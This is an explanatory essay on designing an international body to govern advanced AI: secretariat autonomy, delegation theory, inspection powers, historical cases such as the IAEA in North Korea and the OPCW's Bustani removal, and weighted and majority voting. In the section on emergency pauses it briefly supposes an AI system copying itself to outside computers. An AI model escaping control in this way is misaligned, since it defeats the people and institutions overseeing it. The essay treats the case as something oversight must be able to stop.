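# How to design an international governance body for advanced AI: autonomy, decision rules, discretion, financing, staffing and siting

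## What an international body consists of and what its founders must decide

An international organization is a body that states create by agreement to do a job that none of them can do alone, or that none would trust another to do alone. Examples include the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed dozens of comparable bodies for advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose AI systems. Anyone who founds one will face much the same choices as the founders of earlier organizations.

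Most of these bodies have the same basic structure. A constituent treaty, the agreement between the founding states, creates the organization and sets out its organs and powers. Every member state has a seat in the plenary, which often meets only once a year. A plenary of a hundred or more delegations cannot supervise work week by week, so founders usually add an executive council, a smaller organ of selected member states that makes decisions between plenary meetings. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, does the daily work.

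The IAEA calls its plenary the General Conference and its council the Board of Governors. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, the Conference needs a two-thirds vote to amend the treaty or suspend a member, and the Board needs one to pass the budget or elect the Director General. The Board also has continuing oversight of the agency's work, unlike the Conference, which meets annually. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review of 49 proposals for AI bodies, reports that the legal scholar Simon Chesterman wants an AI agency to have similar continuing oversight.

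An organization is different from a regime, which is the whole set of rules on a subject. In the nuclear case, states established the IAEA in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people think of the agency as enforcing, came in 1968, and the Additional Protocol, which strengthened the agency's verification powers, came only in 1997. The regime also includes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that the IAEA does not run. Some rules, such as diplomatic immunity, have no organization behind them, and some important groupings, such as the G7 and the G20, have no constituent treaty. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for both an agency and the rules that would give it something to inspect, and founders can get the agency years before the rules.

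Whoever drafts the constituent treaty has six questions to answer about how the body will work:

1. What may the secretariat do without asking the member states first?
2. Which members vote, how much does each vote count, and how large a majority binds the rest?
3. How far may the body change or extend its rules without a new treaty?
4. Who pays, and what influence does the money buy?
5. Who works there, and to whom do they answer?
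6. In which country does the body sit, and what can that country do to it?

The founders' decisions depend on one another. For example, a secretariat with wide formal powers has less freedom in practice if it relies on a single large donor.

### The theory of rational design

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) tried to explain the differences between organizations, which scholars had long mostly just described. They presume that states use international institutions to further their own goals and design them accordingly. If that is right, states have reasons for giving every member an equal vote in one organization and weighting votes by economic size in another, or for giving one organization a staff with operating duties and using another for little more than meetings.

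"The Rational Design of International Institutions" sorts design into five dimensions. Membership is who may belong, and scope is the range of issues that the rules cover. Centralization is how far a single body performs the important tasks, from collecting data to judging disputes. Control is how members reach collective decisions. Flexibility is how the rules accommodate new circumstances.

The six questions above divide some of the same material more finely. Voting and finance both fall under control, though Koremenos and colleagues focus on voting. Discretion is a form of flexibility. Autonomy overlaps with centralization but differs from it, since a central office can collect statistics for decades without ever acting independently. The scheme omits siting and mentions staffing only in a remark about electing key officials. These are serious gaps for a body that would send inspectors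 into data centres or hold the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

On this account, the design depends on the problems the states face. They may have a distribution problem, where several deals would leave everyone better off but the states disagree about which to choose. They may have an enforcement problem, where each state has a reason to cheat. The design also depends on how many states there are, how unequal they are, and how uncertain they are about what other states are doing, what other states want, or "the state of the world", meaning the consequences of an action or rule. Each of sixteen conjectures links one of these factors to one dimension of design, holding everything else constant.

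The conjecture most obviously relevant to AI is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. A state that ties itself to rigid rules may discover in five years that they are far more burdensome than it expected, but a state that refuses to sign loses the gains from cooperation. It will stay out if the gains look small and the uncertainty large, but if the gains are worth having, it will sign a deal that it can adjust later. The deal may include an escape clause, which lets one member cope with a shock while the rules stay as they are, or a procedure for rewriting the rules. Commodity agreements typically lapse after five to seven years unless the parties renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for its first thirty years the parties could change it only by unanimous consent, and after that any one of them could press for renegotiation under majority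 rule. By then they had a much better idea of the treaty's burdens and benefits.

The same uncertainty also makes governments want a veto. Because states dislike risk, Koremenos and colleagues expect individual control, the power to block an unwelcome decision, to increase with uncertainty. A government that does not know what next year's models will be able to do has good reason to want rules that can change fast, and equally good reason to want the power to stop any particular change. An escape clause eases this conflict by letting a state in effect veto a rule for itself alone. But it would greatly weaken a limit on dangerous training, because any state could exempt itself.

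Flexibility does not help when states are uncertain about each other's behaviour. If states promise not to develop a weapon but cannot see whether the others are keeping the promise, cooperation by reciprocity breaks down, because nobody can tell a violation from an error or a false alarm. The conjecture is that states then centralize by giving one body the job of collecting and interpreting the evidence. That body need not punish anyone. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), panels judge disputes, and the injured state itself retaliates within limits that the organization authorizes.

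Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in the project's closing article, *Rational Design*, tallied the results of eight studies on subjects from prisoners of war to airline routes. Nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. The link between uncertainty and flexibility had the strongest support, in all five studies that examined it. The expectation that states restrict membership when cheating is the main worry failed in all three studies that addressed it. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who wrote the study of environmental agreements, explained this failure with cases where some states cause the damage and others suffer it. If German factories pollute a river and the Dutch live downstream, an agreement that leaves Germany out can't stop the pollution. An AI agreement without the states where the leading developers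 work would have the same defect.

The score should be discounted somewhat. The three editors asked contributors to start from the editors' concepts, contributors addressed only the conjectures relevant to their own cases, and nobody had to test the conjectures against a rival theory.

### The objection that states copy or impose

Critics doubt that states choose institutions to fit problems. They argue that states often copy an existing body, or that the strongest states impose one that suits them.

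Several cases suggest that an international body's design reflects bargaining among its founders more than the problem it addresses. Japan and Germany have been unable to undo the decision of 1944–45 that denied them permanent seats on the UN Security Council, regardless of the problems the Council now faces. Forethought found many voting rules "hacky and strange", and apparently left over from particular negotiations. Under the interim agreements of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, an important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 percent, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States no longer needed European support. These thresholds are hard to explain by the nature of satellites. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental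 Organizations*, grants that it is intuitive to attribute the growth of informal bodies to new kinds of problem, but calls such explanations "weak and incomplete".

Koremenos and colleagues reply that copying an institution is itself a rational choice when the model "work[s] well in similar settings", and that states also choose among institutions that already exist. For example, the World Intellectual Property Organization looked like the natural home for rules on patents, but the countries that generate most patents moved the issue to the WTO because enforcement there was better. They account for imposition by including unequal power in their theory. States that contribute more, or whose behaviour is vital to success, will demand more control, and the others concede it to keep them in, as with the permanent members' veto in the Security Council.

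This rescues the theory but makes it hard to think of a history that would refute it, because deliberate choice, imitation and later selection now all count as rational design. Even the closing article says that power needs fuller and more explicit treatment. Rational design probably explains about half of why existing bodies look as they do. Founders can still use its conjectures as a checklist, above all to confirm that another setting really is similar to their own before copying what worked there.

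Many proposals for an international AI body start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Maas and Villalobos report Stewart's objection that nobody can safeguard AI systems the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material. He thinks AI governance can learn more from the agency's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Others point out that the agency's Additional Protocol came forty years after its founding, a pace too slow for a technology that changes from year to year.

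### Fixing the tasks

If design should follow the problem, founders should first decide what the body is for. They may find that no new body is necessary, because existing organizations can sometimes take on the work. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have lately preferred to extend existing bodies, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements. Authors who reason from organizations founded decades ago tend to overlook these trends.

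Where a new body makes sense, two publications classify the jobs it could do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) lists eight functions and groups them into four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would do large-scale technical research. The paper does not claim that this grouping is the best one. Maas and Villalobos list seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit distribution.

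The longer list separates writing standards from enforcing limits, which is the most useful difference between the two lists. Once those are separated, four tasks call for quite different kinds of bodies: assessing evidence, setting standards, verifying limits and running a joint laboratory. A body built for one of these tasks can often take on the other jobs too, as the IAEA runs a bank of nuclear fuel alongside its inspections.

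A body that *assesses evidence* produces reports, and its value depends on whether governments believe them. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). When Ho and colleagues wrote, 234 scientists from 66 states had produced its current assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Advanced AI had no comparable literature. Critics add that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, and that companies restrict access to the data an AI panel would need. Broad representation makes a panel legitimate but can make its members less likely to agree on anything definite. The IPCC lets government representatives go through key documents line by line, but their amendments must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Ho and colleagues suspect that a looser, less official panel may cope better with the pace of AI development.

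A body that *sets standards* writes rules which national regulators then apply. It needs no inspectors of its own if states have some other reason to comply. For example, states already close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues, in a proposal summarized by Maas and Villalobos, would apply the same idea to AI by having an international body certify jurisdictions and members impose trade barriers on those that fail. But international standard-setting is slow, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available, so a standard may no longer fit the models it was written for by the time members adopt it. Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical standards, but their governments are much less willing to cooperate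 on ethical ones, which suggests keeping the standards narrowly technical.

To *verify limits* means to check by inspection, measurement or records that members keep their obligations. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive form, an organization examines whether a country has adopted and enforces the right regulations. In the most intrusive form, inspectors enter large data centres. Each step makes agreement harder to reach, because states fear both that rivals will cheat in secret and that inspectors will steal their secrets. Training an advanced model currently takes so much computing power that large efforts are comparatively easy to find, which helps verification, though this may change.

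Ho and colleagues put inspection in the same organization as standard-setting. This has an advantage, since whoever writes a rule knows what it was meant to prevent, but the case for separating the two seems stronger because they have different requirements. Standards have to change often and benefit from the industry's involvement. An inspector needs a fixed rule to measure against, a right of entry that states have accepted in a treaty, and some distance from the companies under inspection.

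A *joint laboratory* has researchers, machines and possibly some of the most dangerous models in the world. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the favourite precedent, but the plans that borrow its name propose very different institutions. The computer scientist Philipp Slusallek wants data and knowledge to flow freely between collaborators. Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium" would be the only advanced facility in the world, would release results only after proving them safe, and would depend on a moratorium everywhere else. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe lies between the two. It would study the models of private developers, who would risk a visiting researcher copying the weights or learning how to rebuild the system. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are closest to the work. Kaushik and Korda object to a crash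 programme on safety because AI safety researchers do not agree on a goal, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single one.

Founders can combine tasks, and Ho and colleagues think that an assessment panel and a safety laboratory would pair well. Other combinations look worse. A laboratory that also carried out inspections would be inspecting its own competitors, and if a panel's findings automatically triggered new limits, governments would try to edit those findings. The table shows roughly what each task, taken alone, requires for each of the six choices.

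| Choice | Assessing evidence | Setting standards | Verifying limits | Running a joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Freedom to publish unwelcome findings | Staff draft, members adopt | Power to start an inspection without a political vote | Day-to-day control of research |
| Decision rules | No votes on the science; consensus on summaries at most | Majorities low enough for regular updates | No veto for the state under suspicion | Extra weight for the main contributors |
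| Discretion | Choice of topics and timing | Wide, because standards date quickly | Narrow on the limits, wider on methods of measurement | Wide on research, narrow on release of models |
| Financing | Little money | A modest, regular budget | Steady money that a member under inspection cannot cut off | Large capital, committed for years |
| Staffing | Credible scientists from many regions | Technical specialists, some with industry experience | Inspectors whom rival states will admit | Leading researchers and engineers, with security vetting |
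| Siting | Almost anywhere | Wherever all delegations can enter | A host that all sides accept, plus access to sites elsewhere | A defended site with ample power and secure computers |

States face these choices in late 2026. They are setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United Nations has its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The leaders' call of September 2026 adds to the pressure, and draft treaties for a verification agency and plans for a joint laboratory are already circulating.

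## How much autonomy the secretariat should have

Some secretariats do little more than keep files and prepare the next meeting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends something close to this for the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. A small core team would carry over from one summit to the next, without a "full-blown bureaucracy", and host governments would keep their say over agendas and invitations. The IAEA's staff can do much more. Their director general can ask a government for access to a building it would rather keep closed. An AI body that checks on developers will need staff with similar powers, and its founders must decide which powers the staff may use without first asking the members.

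### Why states delegate and how they keep control

Political scientists usually approach this question through principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as that between a client and a lawyer. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on behalf of a principal, who must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. In an international organization, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is the agent. Companies, journalists and campaigners may press the staff hard, but they are third parties because they can neither grant nor revoke the secretariat's authority. AI developers would likewise have a great deal of influence but no formal standing.

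States hand work to a secretariat mostly because its staff know more, act faster or look more neutral than any member would. Ministers cannot read training logs, and a council that meets four times a year cannot respond quickly to an accident. Neutrality is probably the hardest of these for a state to provide by itself. If American inspectors reported that a Chinese laboratory had broken a limit on training compute, few people in Beijing would believe them, and Washington would be just as sceptical of Chinese inspectors. *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* (Alter, 2006) takes up Giandomenico Majone's idea of a "fiduciary agent", which the principal deliberately makes independent so that its own promises are credible.

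Agents can also act independently in ways their principals don't want, which Hawkins and colleagues call "agency slack". Officials may shirk, by putting in less effort than they should, or cause slippage, by moving policy towards their own preferences. Member states have complained of both. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt 2022) describes members who concluded that some UN bureaucracies had overstepped their mandates.

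Members can limit slack in the secretariat by screening, monitoring and sanctioning. They screen when they appoint the director-general, and a good appointment can greatly reduce the supervision needed later. They monitor through regular reports, audits and council oversight. They sanction by cutting the budget or removing the director-general. These controls take time and money even when they keep the secretariat perfectly loyal, and members who control it too tightly lose the neutrality they wanted from it.

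Hawkins and colleagues define autonomy as the room for manoeuvre that remains once controls are in place. A body with broad instructions can therefore still have little autonomy. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could largely choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. A broad mandate may therefore not be enough to give a secretariat autonomy if founders don't also limit how members can control it.

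### When delegation pays

A simple model makes the trade-off precise. Suppose the members must set a policy x on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the strictness of a safety test for new AI systems. The best setting, θ, depends on a technical fact that only the staff can discover. The members' loss is the square of the error, (x − θ)², so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same total.

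If the members act without the staff, their best choice is the average value of θ, and their expected loss is the variance of θ. If they delegate, the staff learn θ but aim for θ + b. The bias b is the gap between what the staff want and what the members would want if they knew the same facts. The members then lose b² every time, so they do better by delegating when b² is smaller than the variance. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the variance is 1/12, and delegating is better as long as the bias is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

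This cut-off allows a fair amount of bias. Staff with a bias of 0.1 cause the members a loss of 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from the members' own ignorance. The cut-off also rises with that ignorance, because if θ could lie anywhere in a range of width w, the cut-off becomes 0.29w. On this reasoning, governments that know very little about what the next models will do should accept fairly biased experts.

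Members can do better still by limiting what the staff may choose. Even when members distrust the staff, a limited mandate is often better than none. If the staff lean towards strictness, the best limit is 1 − b, which binds only when θ exceeds 1 − 2b. The members' expected loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, and delegation is now better than no delegation for any bias below 0.5. At a bias of 0.29, where unlimited delegation is no better than none, the limit cuts the loss from 0.083 to about 0.051.

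The most serious omission is disagreement between states. Suppose one state wants a setting 0.25 stricter than θ, another wants one 0.25 laxer, and without a secretariat they would settle on the fixed midpoint of the scale. A neutral secretariat that always picks θ makes both better off by the full 0.083. But if it leans towards the strict state by more than about 0.13, the lax state would prefer to have no secretariat. If each state's preferred setting is instead 0.5 from θ, the lax state would tolerate a lean of only about 0.08. Disagreement therefore doesn't reduce the value of a neutral secretariat, but it means a smaller bias is enough to make one state prefer having none.

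Hawkins and colleagues expect states to be less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge. Koremenos, in a later study of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, found that almost half delegate something, and that delegation to an outside body becomes more common as the parties become more numerous and more different from one another. These claims may be compatible, because states most often delegate dispute resolution, frequently to an existing tribunal or court. States that disagree seem to want a neutral judge, but they are probably much warier of delegating policy to a body whose preferences might differ from their own.

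The model's second omission is private information. Its staff discover θ by themselves, but developers and their governments will hold much of what an AI body needs to know. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) analyses states that have private information and send costly signals about what they want. Delegation helps these states coordinate, but it also gives each one a stronger reason to misrepresent its preferences, because the agent will act on what it hears. This can do enough damage that delegation is not worthwhile. The model also leaves out that members do not know b in advance, that officials may not bother to find out θ, and that a state may ignore what the staff decide.

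### Bureaucracies with authority of their own

The number b also doesn't explain why an organization's staff would want anything different from what the states that wrote its mission statement want. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argue that principal-agent theory has no good explanation either. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations, which counts against the assumption, made by some scholars of American government, that officials want bigger budgets and more turf.

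Their alternative comes from the sociologist Max Weber. People defer to officials because officials apply general rules impersonally and have expertise that others lack. This gives a secretariat authority that the organization's members did not grant and cannot easily withdraw. Officials use this authority mainly when they classify things. For example, the UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee" determines what happens to thousands of people. The staff of an AI body would similarly decide what counts as a frontier model or a serious incident, and those decisions would look technical even when a lot of money depended on them.

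The same habits that give bureaucracies authority can make them fail. Barnett and Finnemore describe several such "pathologies", with examples:

- *Rules become ends in themselves.* The UN has treated elections as the sign of a successful mission, and held them where they were premature. In Bosnia they ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.
- *Officials apply one formula everywhere.* Critics say that the International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis much as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending.
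- *Exceptions turn into routine.* The refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and in safety, but lowered the barriers step by step until involuntary returns became more frequent.
- *Professionals stop hearing outsiders.* World Bank economists described Lesotho in terms that historians and geographers hardly recognized, but that suited the projects the bank knew how to run.
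- *Departments pull in different directions.* In Bosnia, the UN's commitment to neutrality collided with its duty to protect civilians, and it followed contradictory policies.

Barnett and Finnemore expect these tendencies to be worse when the mission is vague, feedback is weak and one profession dominates. An AI safety inspectorate could easily have all three problems. Its staff would mostly share a technical background, and years might pass without an accident to show whether their tests measured anything useful. Inspectors might keep running a test after developers have learned to pass it, or excuse one late report and then let lateness become routine.

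The tools of control work poorly here because officials who follow the rulebook are already doing what they were told. Outside reviewers with access to the raw results would help more than a stricter council. Founders could also require staff to retire each test after a fixed period unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

### What researchers have measured

If bureaucracies' failures come from within, more independent bureaucracies should perform worse. Testing this requires a measure of independence, and most available measures start from written rules.

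Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, which moves a power from states to an independent agent, from pooling, which moves it from each state to a joint decision that can override a national veto. They expect more delegation in larger organizations with broader tasks, where it saves the members more effort. Their Measure of International Authority covers 76 organizations, year by year, from 1950 or their founding to 2010. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), a chapter on the method, describes 34 items on who sits in each organ and what part the organ plays in matters such as admitting members, setting the budget and making policy. The coders worked from treaties, statutes and rules of procedure, so the scores measure each organ's formal powers.

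Other indexes have similar limits. *The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) derives an index from design features that make an institution independent of states, but applies it only to regional integration arrangements. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder) codes more than 200 organs of 34 organizations from 1920 to 2013, also based on their institutional design. Bauer and Ege's index comes closest to the founders' question because it covers secretariats in particular, but it also measures formal autonomy.

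Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, compared the written rules with practice. He took 53 organizations and asked the head of each one who really proposes policies, drafts the budget and sets the agenda, and how the governing bodies really decide. He added financial data on how much money came from sources other than states. A second index scored the same six items from constitutions and rules of procedure. The correlation between the two was only 0.35, which means that formal rules accounted for about an eighth of the variation in practice. (Lall calls this statistically insignificant, which is odd, since a correlation of that size among 53 cases would normally pass the usual tests.)

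He then compared both indexes with performance ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. Autonomy in practice was associated with better performance in all six of his main models, and the link was significant at the 1 percent level in five. Formal autonomy had no significant link in any. Lall's explanation is that states are often the ones who misbehave. Before an organization exists, they want it to serve their common interests, but once it is running, each is tempted to use it for national purposes, and no higher authority protects the staff.

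The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme, both based in Rome, have almost the same membership, a similar mission, about 4,000 full-time staff each, and founding rules that give the staff wide powers. At the FAO, however, committees of state delegates draw up the main policies and the budget, and the governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus even though the constitution provides for majority votes. At the World Food Programme, the staff write the plans and states mostly approve them. Lall ranked 50 organizations on ratings by the British and Australian governments, averaging the two where both had rated the same body. The World Food Programme came eighth from the top and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

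This is the best evidence available, but it supports less than it seems to. The data cover a single point in time, and good performance may lead states to grant more freedom, just as Lall found that poor performance led them to grant less at the FAO. More than three-quarters of the organizations work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, where a state rarely fears that the staff will expose its secrets. Only three of the index's six items concern what the staff do. Organizations also score points for majority voting among the members (one item) and for income that states do not control (two items), so one with a rather timid secretariat could still score well.

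Lall found that practical autonomy was higher in organizations with technically complex work, and in those with partners outside government who had the means and the motive to defend them. An AI body's work would be technically complex by nature. Finding suitable partners would be harder, because the richest candidates are the companies it would inspect. Universities and national AI safety institutes would be safer partners, but they have less money.

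### The special inspection in North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992. In May the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant, and their chemistry suggested several operations in different years. If so, North Korea had undeclared plutonium. American satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that looked like storage for reprocessing waste.

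On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, outside the routine schedule, of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. Blix went to the Board of Governors, which looked at the photographs in a closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to reconsider leaving but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 a deal with the United States froze the Yongbyon plant but put off the question of past plutonium for years, and the special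 inspection never took place.

The staff's autonomy worked well until the inspectors were refused entry. They could take samples, and Blix could ask for access, without a vote, and the Board backed him in a little over two weeks. More autonomy would not have got the inspectors inside, because only other states could have imposed serious consequences for the refusal. The staff were also open to suspicion of bias because, although they found the discrepancy in the samples themselves, the photographs came from one member with an obvious interest in the result. An AI inspectorate that relied on American intelligence to find hidden data centres would face the same suspicion.

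### The removal of José Bustani, 2002

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him without opposition, a year before his first term ended.

Early in 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, set out to remove Bustani. It accused him of mismanaging the finances, demoralizing the staff and taking ill-considered initiatives. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, since OPCW inspections there would have weakened the American case for war. In March the executive council voted on a motion of no confidence in him. The motion won 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, but fell short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States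 then obtained a special session of the plenary, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so about a third of the membership was enough.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal overturned his dismissal. It held that he had been entitled to due process and that members cannot end a director-general's fixed term at will, because that would expose officials to political pressure. It awarded him his salary for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for a year.

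Whichever side was right about the motives, the judgment cost the members little, and every later director-general could see what had happened. A treaty for an AI body should list the grounds for removal, give the director-general a hearing before an independent panel, and require a majority of all members, so that abstentions count against dismissal. It still has to allow removal, because some directors-general are incompetent or dishonest, and members who cannot dismiss one will look for other ways to get rid of him, such as withholding the organization's funding.

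### The powers an AI secretariat might hold

Founders can give the secretariat more autonomy over some powers than others. Some powers carry little risk, and mistakes in using them are easy to correct, while others could stop a company's main project.

*Publishing findings* should be the staff's decision. If members can suppress reports, the public can't rely on the favourable ones, because unfavourable ones may have been withheld. Members do have legitimate worries about the contents, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could be dangerous, and developers have trade secrets to protect. A fair compromise would give the state concerned a few weeks to request the removal of particular passages, but no power over the conclusions. An independent reviewer would settle disputes.

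The case for letting staff *demand records* without the council's approval is nearly as strong. These records might include logs of the computing power used in a training run, safety test results and incident reports. The North Korean affair began with a routine declaration that did not match the evidence, and staff can find such mismatches only if they can ask routine questions often. If the council had to approve each request, making one would amount to an accusation. Members fear that officials will search for wrongdoing without specific grounds, or that a rival government will obtain the documents, a risk that depends partly on whom the staff are loyal to. The treaty can address much of this by listing the types of records staff may demand and by letting them read the most sensitive ones only on the developer's premises.

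*Starting an inspection* is harder. The need for speed is a stronger reason to let the staff decide than it was in 1993. Nuclear waste is difficult to move and leaves traces for decades, whereas an operator can delete logs or copy a model to another country within hours. Two weeks of debate would probably be too long. But a false alarm would expose a company's most valuable secrets, and a director-general who acted on a tip from one government might be serving that government's interests. Routine visits at declared sites should need no approval. For undeclared sites, the director-general could start an inspection on written evidence, and it would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. The inspection could still be refused, as Blix found, so the members have to agree beforehand on the consequences of a refusal.

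*Declaring a capability threshold crossed* means finding, for example, that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. This is a question of fact, the staff know more about it than the members do, and the members have a stake in the answer. Under these conditions, delegation is preferable in the simple model. As a precedent, the World Health Organization's director-general declares a public health emergency of international concern after hearing an expert committee, without a vote of the members. But present tests of AI capabilities are much less settled than tests for a virus. The members should also choose the threshold themselves, because that requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

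The consequences of the declaration matter as much as who makes it. An automatic ban would give governments a strong reason to pressure the staff, while a declaration with no consequences would carry no more weight than any other report. One middle course is for the declaration to require the council to meet within days and respond publicly.

*Ordering a halt* to a training run or a deployment should stay with the members, except in an emergency. A halt can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and erase a state's lead over a rival. The staff also can't enforce one, since only a national government can send someone to switch off the machines. States will resist giving unelected officials the power to order halts, with good reason. In an emergency that can't wait for a meeting, such as a system copying itself to outside computers, the director-general could have the power to order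 a pause of perhaps 72 hours. The pause would apply only to named systems and lapse unless the council extended it. A mistaken three-day pause would do limited harm. The greater danger is that the director-general never dares to use the power, and protection from arbitrary dismissal would reduce that danger more than any wording in the mandate.

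## Who votes, with what weight and by what majority

Suppose the director-general of an AI body has ordered a 72-hour pause, and the council must decide whether to extend it. Even if the staff have excellent evidence, the outcome also depends on how many votes each member has, how many votes an extension needs, and what happens to the pause if the council can't agree.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the major voting systems and judged all of them "controversial and unsatisfactory in various ways". They blame power politics less than the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions while protecting each member's legitimate interests. They sort voting rules by five features: whether every state has the same number of votes, how large a majority a decision needs, whether states vote in separate chambers, how much authority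 the voting body has, and whether the rules vary by type of decision. Founders should also decide which outcome stands when no majority forms, since this can matter more than the size of the majority.

### Equal or weighted votes

Most UN agencies give each state one vote. This rule follows from the legal equality of states and avoids arguments over a formula for weighting votes. But it lets a majority of small states create obligations that fall mainly on a few large ones. Large states tolerate equal votes in the UN General Assembly partly because most of its resolutions do not bind them.

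Weighted voting requires a measure of each member's importance that the members accept. Forethought dates the practice to the commodity organizations formed after the First World War, where a state's imports or exports of the commodity were an obvious measure.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, weights votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. Economic size determines most of a member's quota, which the IMF measures in its own unit, the special drawing right (SDR). A member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which the IMF fixes at 5.502 percent of all votes. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists 831,407 votes for the United States, or 16.53 percent, and 2,752 for Armenia. Each member then had about 1,460 basic votes, which made up more than half of Armenia's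 total and almost none of the American total. Basic votes cut the ratio of American to Armenian votes from over 600 to 1 to about 300 to 1. Armenia also shares its seat on the executive board with other members. In 2017 its director cast votes on behalf of a group that included Belgium, Israel and Luxembourg.

Voting weights go out of date, and the members who benefit from the old ones can often prevent a change. In 2017 China had 6.09 percent of the votes at the IMF and Japan had 6.16 percent, although China's economy was more than twice as large. Changing the quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 percent, can block a change alone. In December 2010 the governors agreed on a package to give emerging economies more weight. It still lacked enough acceptances in 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014) and took effect only in January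 2016. Nordquist and Christoph (*Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, 2024) expect the next real opportunity for reform in 2028 and name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role as a main obstacle.

Posner and Sykes suggest weighting votes instead by how much a state cares about each decision. In "quadratic voting", members buy votes, and the total price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. A state with a lot at stake can outvote several that barely care, but it pays heavily to do so. They concede the idea may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. In an AI body it would also favour the richest states, which are mostly the ones with developers to regulate.

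### How large a majority

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, ask which majority a rational person would choose when writing a constitution. One of the two costs she faces is the "external cost", the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her wishes. It falls as the required majority rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then block any decision that would hurt her.

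The second cost is the time and bargaining that agreement takes. It rises slowly at first as the required majority grows. If a proposal needs 12 votes out of 20 and one member asks too much for its support, the others can turn to someone else. They can't do that when the rule is close to unanimity, so every member has a reason to hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock count the deals that never happen as part of this cost. The best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that unanimity would always be best if reaching a decision cost nothing.

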